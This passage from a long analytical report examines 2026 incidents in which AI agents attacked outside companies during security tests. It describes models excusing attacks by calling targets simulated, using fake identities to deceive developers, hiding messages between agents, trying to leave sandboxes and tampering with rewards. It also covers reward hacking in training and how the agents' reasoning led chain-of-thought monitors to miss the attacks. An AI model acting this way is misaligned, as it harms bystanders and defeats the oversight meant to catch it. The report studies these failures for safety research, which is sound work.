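| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

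Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but apparently for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that one wouldn't work. If those reasons are accurate, a more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 could be dangerous, and the 40% of runs in which Mythos 5 didn't reach delivery are not very reassuring either. The reasons are only indicative, because they come from the models' chains of thought and many runs contained a mixture of reasons.

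Models often attacked even when they had thought about the harm they might cause. They reasoned about undesirable real-world consequences in between 40% (Mythos 5) and 99% (GPT-6 Astra) of the runs that included an attack. Some models accepted side effects on bystanders, some treated a routine message telling them to carry on as permission to attack, and others argued that they were expected to attack as part of the task.

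Every model except GPT-6 Astra said more often that the online services it was using were real than that they were simulated. Mythos 5 could accept that it was on the real GitHub and still treat the people there as part of its task. In most of their excuses in these runs, the models claimed to have permission, and calling the targets simulated was just one way of doing so.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than the two earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive developers. The model usually wrote, correctly, that its results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack outsiders on the real internet. It still broke the limits of its task.

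The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' greater awareness of being tested, but AISI itself says it can't tell.

### Three other ways to read the evidence

AISI suggests that Mythos 5's training in good behaviour may have generalised poorly. The model may have learned to give the right answer when somebody asks about harm, without learning to apply it 1,000 steps into a difficult task. This explains the gap between the model's answers and its actions well. It also explains why a scope reminder worked best as the last thing the model read, since that resembles getting a direct instruction from a person. It explains less well why the model's answers also got worse as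 the attack went on.

This reading is compatible with motivated reasoning. A model that has learned to avoid harm in conversation but to finish tasks whatever the consequences during long runs might well produce arguments that make these two behaviours look consistent. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions help them finish the task, but they had no access to that training.

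The justifications may also have almost no effect on what the models do. Models write reasoning before they act, and a passage about simulations may just be text that tends to come before an attack in a security exercise. "Motivated reasoning" would then be a misleading name, because it suggests that the model needed to persuade itself. Mythos 5's reruns fit this explanation quite well, since its actions barely changed when its statements did. The research model's reruns don't fit it, because a single inserted sentence determined whether the model stopped. Anthropic could resolve the question for Mythos 5 by inserting a sentence into its reasoning that says the target is certainly real. If the model still attacked just as often, that would show that the justifications have little effect on its actions.

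The most sympathetic reading is that the models were truly uncertain whether their targets were real. They could reasonably wonder where the simulation ended, because their tasks were simulated even though the internet wasn't, and many of the websites they had seen in training were fake. This explains part of the research model's behaviour and Mythos 5's first few steps. But a truly uncertain agent should check its guess, or avoid actions that would be terrible if the guess were wrong. Mythos 5 did neither, and it grew more confident that its targets were simulated as the evidence against this accumulated.

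The best explanation for Mythos 5's behavior is probably that it had a strong tendency to continue with the task and its reasoning adapted to that tendency. Anthropic and AISI reached this view using different incidents and somewhat different methods, although they shared findings and both relied heavily on AI graders. It is less clear whether motivated reasoning set Mythos 5 apart from other models. On Anthropic's test of biased reasoning, which scores models from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while several older Claude models averaged more than 5. Yet one of those older models, Opus 4.6, did severe harm in 21% of the simulated capture-the-flag runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Recklessness or a greater ability to carry out an attack may explain more of the difference.

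### How the reasoning misleads monitors

Many developers use AI monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. This works well when an agent writes that its plan is "arguably unauthorized", as one of OpenAI's did, but badly when the agent has argued itself into believing, or at least writing, that nothing it does is real.

Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, designed to review records after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated and the activity as allowed. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

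Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would make some attacks harder to detect. The same monitor caught the research model's attack only because the model's reasoning acknowledged the harm it had done. The actions alone looked much like an ordinary security exercise. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

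A monitor would need to check the network traffic itself to determine whether the environment is simulated without relying on the agent's claims. Having the testers tell the monitor would have failed in Anthropic's tests, because they also believed that the environment was sealed.

Monitors that judge each action before it runs depend less on the model admitting what it is doing. Anthropic tested the one built into its coding product, which would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. When blocked, Mythos 5 often tried something similar, though Anthropic saw only simple attempts. After the incidents, Anthropic built live monitors to detect sandbox escapes, and they reliably caught all of these behaviours.

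The problem also occurs outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that its surroundings are fake. This is sensible, because a model that is willing to do harm in a simulation could do real harm if it mistakes real work for a simulation.

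## Training that rewards shortcuts

AISI could only guess how training had shaped Mythos 5, but OpenAI and Anthropic could search their own training records. OpenAI found that cheating had scored well and become more common, while Anthropic found no single root cause. Experiments show that rewarding shortcuts can turn a well-behaved model into one that attacks outside companies in simulation. Rewarding shortcuts is therefore a plausible cause of the incidents, although the evidence is stronger for OpenAI's agents than for Claude.

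### How a rare shortcut takes over

The problem is older than language models. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent in a boat-racing game that earned more points by circling and hitting targets than by finishing the race.

Suppose an agent's training task is to repair a booking program for Quillmoor Haulage, but a fault in the task makes honest attempts fail nine times out of ten. In one attempt, the agent alters the test that checks its work, and the grader records a pass. The grader can't distinguish this pass from an honest one, so training makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in that attempt.

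A common way to do this is a policy gradient, which adjusts the model after an attempt as follows:

Δθ = η × A × ∇θ log π(attempt)

Here θ stands for the billions of numbers inside the model, and Δθ is the change to them. The probability that the model produces this attempt is π(attempt), and the ∇ term gives the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. The advantage, A, is the attempt's score minus the average score on the task. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The update makes attempts more likely if they score above average and less likely if they score below it.

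*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) works out how such updates change the probability of an attempt. For a single task, a simplified version is:

Δp = η × p × A

Here p is the share of attempts that use a strategy, and A is that strategy's average advantage. Because p appears on the right-hand side, a successful strategy's share grows in proportion to its current size, as a population does.

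Say 1% of attempts use the shortcut and always score 1, while honest attempts score 0.1 on average. The average over all attempts is 0.109, so the shortcut's advantage is 0.891. With a learning rate of 0.5 (chosen to keep the example short), the first update raises the shortcut's share from 1% to about 1.4%. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Updates | Attempts using the shortcut | Average score |
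|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.11 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 32% | 0.39 |
| 15 | 83% | 0.85 |
| 20 | 99% | 0.99 |

A developer who watched only the average score would think the model was getting much better at repairing software.

If the task worked and honest attempts scored 0.9, the shortcut would reach only about 2.6% after 20 updates. Broken tasks are especially dangerous in training because honest attempts at them earn almost no reward, so little competes with the shortcut.

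The formula also shows why some models never learn to cheat. If p is zero, it stays at zero, so a model must find the shortcut by chance before training can strengthen it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that small open models learned reward hacking very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for it. More capable models find more shortcuts, so training has more of them to strengthen. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes the same "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the strategies a model starts with strongly affect which one it ends up using.

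### From one trick to a general strategy

Altering a test is very different from attacking a company, so training can explain the incidents only if what a model learns on one task affects its behaviour on others. This can happen because training on each task adjusts the same numbers inside the model. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained in four environments with different kinds of loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to. Some of the strategies they learned were general rather than specific to one task.

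Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, examines why some traits spread during training and others don't. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures on a trait. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as trying to please the grader.

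Extending the example shows why. Suppose training contains 100 kinds of task, each with its own flaw. A trick that works on only one kind becomes more common only when that kind comes up, about once in 100 updates, but a habit of working out what the grader checks can become more common at every update. If this habit starts in 0.01% of attempts and grows by about 45% with each update, it passes 1% after 13 updates, probably before the trick has grown at all.

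*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking becomes dominant if the training tasks are varied enough, even if it starts out extremely rare. Toy models leave out a lot, including that graders sometimes catch cheating. But if the prediction is right, developers can't solve the problem just by adding more kinds of task.

### OpenAI's review of its training runs

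After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used AI to search the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs, including training runs of the models involved. OpenAI found many cases that closely fit the mechanism.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the results. The agent found a flaw that gave it direct access to the hidden copy, and it submitted a duplicate. The grader rewarded this, and training strengthened the behaviour.

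In another, an agent had to publish a post with a specific time on a simulated social media site that had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the time. It also got a reward. The task had nothing to do with hacking, yet it taught the model that taking control of a machine can be a good way to finish a job.

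OpenAI reports that cheating increased over the training runs that led to the incident. Most of it was fairly mild, such as finding answers on public websites. The company also notes that developers sometimes want a model to find a clever shortcut, so it can be hard to decide what to penalise. During part of one training run, the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack also began probing out-of-scope infrastructure more often, especially when a tool or connection didn't work as expected.

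The results for communication between agents were different. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly constant over that run, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data without permission, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this behaviour began with training on its official tool for working with other agents, where cooperation was rewarded. Some agents left notes in shared systems as a memory aid or as a test. Others found the notes and realised that other agents were using the same systems.

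The research model had also done part of its training while agents had a message board and internet access through the package service. When OpenAI blocked the old methods in July, agents running on this model soon found another way to leave messages on the same service. This is some of the most specific evidence that training contributed to the attack, because the model had been able to practise a similar trick on the same software.

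The rising rates are not conclusive evidence that training encouraged cheating, because the model was also becoming more capable and might have found more ways to cheat without being more inclined to use them. OpenAI could test this by repeating part of the training with the flawed tasks fixed. But the review shows that the grader rewarded some of this behaviour, and training should make rewarded behaviour more common.

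### Anthropic's search for a root cause

To find where the biased reasoning in Mythos 5's attack came from, Anthropic used AI to flag training episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it. The flagged share fell during Mythos 5's training, from 3.4% of episodes early on to 2.0% late in the run. It should have risen if training had strengthened this habit. The share also fell for Mythos Preview and stayed fairly flat for three other models.

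The examples were much milder than the incident. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check for what it was doing. In others, it guessed what an answer key contained or found a loophole in the rules. In 0.5%, it claimed that the situation wasn't real.

Anthropic then searched for reckless or dishonest acts that a model excused by saying its environment was simulated. These appeared in about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes. They were concentrated in tasks that involved using websites and applications, and some of these tasks had a fault that made the intended solution impossible. The model guessed passwords, made up personal information and, in one case, paid with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was in "a sandbox anyway".

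In the affected task families, this behaviour fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training. Opus 5's late rate was higher, at 0.21%, although Opus 5 behaved much better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's later simulations. This rate is therefore a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

The websites in these training tasks really were fake. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in one. This could explain why Mythos 5 most often justified its actions by saying the environment was simulated, even if no grader ever rewarded biased reasoning.

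Anthropic reasonably concludes that its training doesn't obviously encourage biased reasoning, but falling rates of such reasoning don't rule out training as a cause. A habit can exist before reinforcement learning begins, and occasional rewards may keep it from disappearing. Severity can also change without affecting the rate. OpenAI would have missed its most worrying result on communication if it had counted only how often agents sent messages.

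Another difference is that OpenAI mainly counted forbidden actions, while Anthropic, in this part of its search, looked for a style of reasoning. A model can learn to take shortcuts without arguing for them more often. Anthropic itself suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave a sandbox. In simulated coding tasks unrelated to security, Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, but the newer Mythos 5.1 never did.

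### The training that Mythos 5 missed

Anthropic found clearer evidence about what reduces biased reasoning. It builds training tasks, called alignment environments, that reward good judgement. In one kind, Anthropic makes an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. In the formula, this makes the shortcut's advantage negative.

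Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included a few early alignment environments. The second left them out and penalised the model for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic had weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy, and employees found the second version much more usable. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, so Anthropic released the second version.

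Anthropic now calls leaving out the environments a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, it resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway point with a broader set of alignment environments. The average score on its test of biased reasoning, where lower is better, was 5.2 at the midway point. It fell to 4.1 in the released model and to 2.8 in the version trained with the broader set.

This is good evidence that the extra training helps, since both versions started from the same checkpoint. It doesn't show that the early environments would have prevented the PyPI attack, because the follow-up used a broader set and measured behaviour only in simulation. The penalty for questions may also have mattered, because a model that has learned to avoid asking questions may be less likely to ask whether it has permission. Anthropic doesn't report testing this separately.

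Good behaviour learned in training can spread to new situations, just as bad behaviour can. OpenAI found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training hadn't covered.

### Training a model to cheat

The most direct way to test the shortcut explanation is to reward shortcuts on purpose. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did an early version of this in 2025. They taught a model about reward hacking through specially written documents or prompts, then trained it on real coding tasks that it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned and attempt sabotage, although the training tasks didn't require any of this.

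*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in that study: preventing the cheating, making the model's safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last is known as inoculation prompting. The idea is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to see itself as breaking rules.

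Later results show that learning to cheat doesn't always make a model dangerous in other ways. When AISI tried to reproduce the study with open models, the models consistently learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* found cheating without serious wider misbehaviour when reinforcement learning was the only training used.

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment was closer to the incidents. It followed months of trouble with flawed training tasks. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April, Anthropic froze its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking and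 broken set-ups.

To see what could happen without such checks, Qi, Wright and colleagues (*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, 2026) trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments that they knew it could cheat on. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, attacked outside companies in simulated security tests. It also tampered with its own reward, gave bioweapons advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The checkpoint it started from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

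In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, the model whose training rewarded cheating attacked in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. In another simulation, the same model found notes from an agent that had considered a similar attack and stopped for ethical reasons. The model checked whether the target was real, found that it seemed to be, and attacked anyway.

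These experiments are strong evidence that rewarding cheating can lead models to attack outsiders. Extra training alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the production models had also been through extensive reinforcement learning. It could in principle explain part of the difference, since the starting checkpoint had less training overall.

All 80 training environments allowed cheating, which is an unusually high proportion, so the experiments can't show how much cheating in a normal training run would make a model dangerous. The attack rates also come only from simulations.

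Hacker-Opus is also an imperfect match for Mythos 5. It attacked targets it had described as real, while Mythos 5 always had some excuse when it did severe harm in simulation and never attacked in the Hugging Face simulation. These differences support Anthropic's view that cheating in training is not the only cause of its incidents.

### Whether models follow the grader

A model that cheats may have learned a narrow trick, or it may be trying to work out what the grader wants. Both earn a good score, so they are hard to tell apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

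The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on made-up documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest. The researchers call the model reward-seeking if each copy does whatever it believes the grader rewards.

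They used training documents because a capable model might disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt, or recognise it as a test.

They tried this on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as training went on.

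The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it was exposed to any documents. It stopped after exposure to documents saying that the grader preferred honesty, even though the same documents implied that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. This suggests that it hadn't been breaking the promise simply to finish the task.

Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding evaluations in which authorities conflicted over trivial preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. The model increasingly sided with the grader over other authorities as training continued. Its choices changed comparatively little when neither authority was a grader, so the late checkpoint had not just become more suggestible.

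In a second experiment, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b given reward-hacking training shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Learning to cheat seems to have made the model more responsive to graders' preferences in general.

The results may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model would have had. The o3 results show that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but not that it always does.

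### Reward, task or habit

An agent might take a harmful shortcut because it wants a high score, because it wants to finish the task whatever the score, or because it is repeating, out of habit, something that worked in training, without aiming at either. ("Wants" here means only that the agent adjusts its behaviour to reach a result.) *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) offers a useful way to think about such habits, as computations inside the model that certain situations trigger and that training strengthens or weakens.

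Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes the first tendency, reward-seeking, from reward hacking. The boat in the racing game was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward, so it wasn't reward-seeking. A model that avoids cheating only because it expects the grader to catch it is reward-seeking but isn't reward hacking. It looks well behaved until it expects to get away with cheating.

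The three tendencies predict different responses to the same change.

| What the investigators change | If the agent wants a high score | If it wants to finish the task | If it is repeating a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns that the grader penalises the shortcut | It stops | It continues if the shortcut really finishes the task | It probably continues |
| The agent learns that nobody will score the run | It has no reason to cheat | It continues | It continues if the situation resembles its training |
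| The agent gets a way to stop without a penalty | It stops if success looks unlikely | It keeps trying while success seems possible | It may not notice the option |

The clearest sign of reward-seeking in the Hugging Face attack is that agents held correct flags but didn't submit them because they predicted that a scorer would disqualify them. An agent trying only to complete the task would have submitted its flag. OpenAI also found that the models' attempts to disguise their cheating almost all targeted automated graders, with little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers.

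Meinke argues that the agents must have been reward-seeking because hacking Hugging Face could hardly have earned a reward in training. This argument is weaker than the evidence about the flags, because OpenAI's review found that training had rewarded taking control of machines and other forms of probing. Much of the attack therefore extended what the model had already practised.

Reward-seeking also doesn't explain why some agents sacrificed their own tasks to help others. A plausible explanation is a habit of cooperation learned with OpenAI's official tool. Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the o3 study, points out that the models in that study almost certainly had no training in working with other agents, whereas newer ones presumably do. He thinks the most important thing to understand next is the agents that didn't act like simple reward-seekers. The agents in this attack probably had a mixture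 of tendencies.

Anthropic's models are harder to classify. Its research model took a penalty-free exit every time Anthropic offered one just after the target went down, which is evidence against a determination to finish at any cost. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times. Mythos 5's behaviour looks more like a drive to finish or a habit, since it continued for more than a thousand actions and a reminder about scope stopped working within a few turns. Højmark and colleagues' method could help explain this behaviour. Investigators could train copies of Mythos 5 to believe that graders penalise out-of-scope attacks, then check whether the attacks stop.

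The right fix depends on whether a model has learned a narrow habit or is reward-seeking. Repairing the faulty tasks and training the model on good ones should weaken a narrow habit, but may only teach a reward-seeker what graders now check. Højmark and colleagues warn that a competent reward-seeker can score just as well in training as a model that does what its developers intend, so training has nothing to correct. Hacker-Opus shows how this could mislead a developer, because it seemed aligned in tests that had no obvious grader or no way to earn a high score by misbehaving.

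## Limits on predicting what a deep-learning system will do

Every developer has to judge a model from the runs they have observed, but the model may be dangerous in a situation that nobody has tested. Hacker-Opus is an extreme case of this problem.

This largely explains why Anthropic released Mythos 5 without knowing how it would behave on a broken task. It explains much less well why testers left agents with a route to the internet, because people had foreseen that general kind of failure.

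### Why nobody can check a network like ordinary code

If an ordinary program accepts a forged credential, an engineer can find the code that checks credentials and see what is wrong with it. A language model has no such code, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and no single number controls whether it leaves strangers alone. Tools that interpret a model's activations give some clues, but they produced only weak evidence about Mythos 5.

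Nobody has a full specification to check the network against. A rule for a package service can be exact, such as a list of addresses it may contact, but a rule for an agent, such as "don't harm outsiders", depends on who counts as an outsider, what counts as harm and what the testers have authorised. Opus 4.7 could have accepted this rule and still attacked the company with the familiar name, because it mistook the company for part of the exercise.

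That leaves testers with trying inputs and watching what happens. Suppose a model reads texts of 1,000 tokens, and each position can hold any of 100,000 tokens. The number of possible texts is:

100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000

Testers can't try every text a model might receive. A trillion tests a second for every atom in the observable universe (about 10^80), run since the Big Bang, would have covered about 10^110 texts. Most possible texts are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try. Agents in long security tests can read and write millions of tokens, which makes the number of possible texts even larger.

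Formal verification can cover every input to an ordinary program with one proof, but it needs an exact specification. Researchers have proved narrow facts about small networks, for example that no tiny change to a particular image will change the label the network gives it. Nobody has come close to proving that a large language model won't attack strangers.

### What Rice's theorem proves

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem to argue that AI behaviour is unpredictable in principle. The theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, applies to any property that concerns what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

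No checker can always tell whether a program will launch an attack. Adding a final step that launches an attack to any harmless program creates a new program that attacks if and only if the original finishes. A checker that could always tell whether a program attacks could therefore always tell whether a program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but a proof about a particular program may still be possible. The theorem also assumes programs with unlimited memory, whereas a real model has a fixed number of parameters and reads a limited amount of text. In principle, somebody could check what such a model does with every possible input. An agent can also store things on a computer, but that memory is finite too.

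For a real model, the obstacle is the work of checking 10^5,000 texts, not undecidability. Better methods can reduce that work, because testers don't need to try every text if they can find the dangerous ones.

### Six harmful runs in 141,006

In July, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If every run has the same independent chance of harm, *p*, the chance of seeing at least one harmful run in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For this to reach 95%, a tester needs:

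*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/23,500) ≈ 70,000 runs

A test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of finding any harm. Even if 1,000 runs produce no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, 141,006 runs would include more than 400 harmful ones.

The six real runs weren't independent, because four came from a single task and attacked the same company. Counting three incidents instead of six runs gives a rate of one in 47,000. At that rate, it would take about 141,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident, roughly as many as Anthropic searched. With only three incidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 16,000 to one in 230,000. The rate is also an average over different models and tasks, so it isn't a good estimate for any one model or task.

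### The situation that Anthropic hadn't tested

A rate of one in 23,500 suggests that the models almost never misbehave. But a low average can hide a very high rate in one rare situation:

chance of harm = chance of the situation × chance of harm in that situation

If a situation comes up once in 20,000 runs and a model does harm in 80% of those cases, the overall rate of harm is one in 25,000 runs.

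Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. It later built a replica of such an exercise. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Using the replica, a tester would need only two runs for a 97% chance of seeing Mythos 5 do severe harm, and about eight runs for a similar chance with either newer model.

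Even if the AI auditor inflated these figures and the true rate for Mythos 5 were only 20%, 14 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, so the difficult part was thinking of the situation to test.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, Mythos 5 seemed about as well aligned as its predecessor, Mythos Preview. A later Anthropic test of biased reasoning showed a difference that the earlier tests had missed. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, compared with 4 for Mythos 5 (lower is better).

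A model's behaviour in one situation may also be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Anthropic tested eight models in the replica and on coding tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

| Model | Did severe harm in the replica | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
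| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The correlation between the models' rankings on the two tests is exactly zero. Eight models are too few to show that the tests are unrelated, and Anthropic warns that the order may depend on details of the auditor. But a developer who had run only the sandbox test would have thought Mythos 5.1 was nearly perfect.

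The same model can behave very differently even in similar incidents. Anthropic reran incidents with other models, starting at the points where the original models had made harmful decisions. Opus 5 always declined to continue from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, but it almost never declined from the point where the research model turned to its target's neighbours. Each rerun lasted a single turn and started from another model's actions, so the results are only a rough guide to what Opus 5 would do by itself.

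Anthropic has since made the replica and the sandbox tasks a standard part of its testing before release. It is also adding tests with several agents and runs that last thousands of turns. These changes should catch a repeat of the 2026 incidents, but Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate rare behaviour without running a model millions of times. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that produces a safe answer in one test may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for each prompt and look at how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases.

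They found that the growth roughly follows a power law:

−log Q(*n*) = C × *n*^(−*k*)

Here Q(*n*) is the chance of harm that only one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds, and C and *k* are constants estimated from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing harm, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by two-thirds.

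| Number of prompts | Chance of harm from the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 60 |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive later. If no test prompt resembles a broken task with an open internet connection, the forecast can't account for that situation.

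*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a single prompt produces a harmful answer. The method alters a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then weights each answer to correct for the change. For example, if the altered model gives a harmful answer 2,000 times as often as the original, each harmful answer counts as 1/2,000. A hundred harmful answers in 500 samples would then imply a rate of one in 10,000 for the original model. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original model.

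A single answer can be a misleading guide to a model's behavior. In one study, researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 313 harmful requests. Only 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer when the researchers took the model's most likely answer to each, but 74% produced at least one when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. Innocent rewording of a request could also change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so even an accurate estimate for one prompt may not apply to a similar one.

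Altering activations requires access to the inside of the model, but the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only the model's answers. It generates prompts, keeps those with the most extreme results, varies them and repeats. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues have tested the method on excessively long and repetitive answers, which are much easier to score than an attack on a company. They warn that their probabilities depend on how they generate the prompts and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

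OpenAI has tried to solve this problem by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations with an existing model, replace that model's last reply with one from the new model, and count the bad replies. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

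The method usually predicted the rate of a behavior to within a factor of two to five. Its worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for the model's habit of using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

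Rare disasters are harder to predict. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The conversations used in the simulation also come from an older model, so they may not contain situations that only a more capable model gets into. For example, none of them would have included 1,200 agents sharing a message board.

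Williams and colleagues have begun to extend the method to coding agents, using another AI model to simulate the tools. When the simulator had enough information about the original run, an AI judge could barely tell its results from real ones. They also try to reproduce temporary faults, because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. Such failures were one of the main triggers of the 2026 incidents.

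### Erratic errors and consistent ones

Prediction also depends on whether a model fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. If the right answer to a question is A and a model always answers B, its error is all bias. If it answers B, C and D at random, much more of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

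Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models became more consistent on easy questions, but often not on hard ones. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

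The same measure gives mixed results for Anthropic's replica. If a model does harm in a share *h* of runs, the error is *h*, the bias² is *h*² and the variance is *h*(1 − *h*). The error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, or 1 − *h*. It is 18% for Mythos 5, whose failures were mostly consistent, and 69% for Opus 5, whose failures were mostly erratic.

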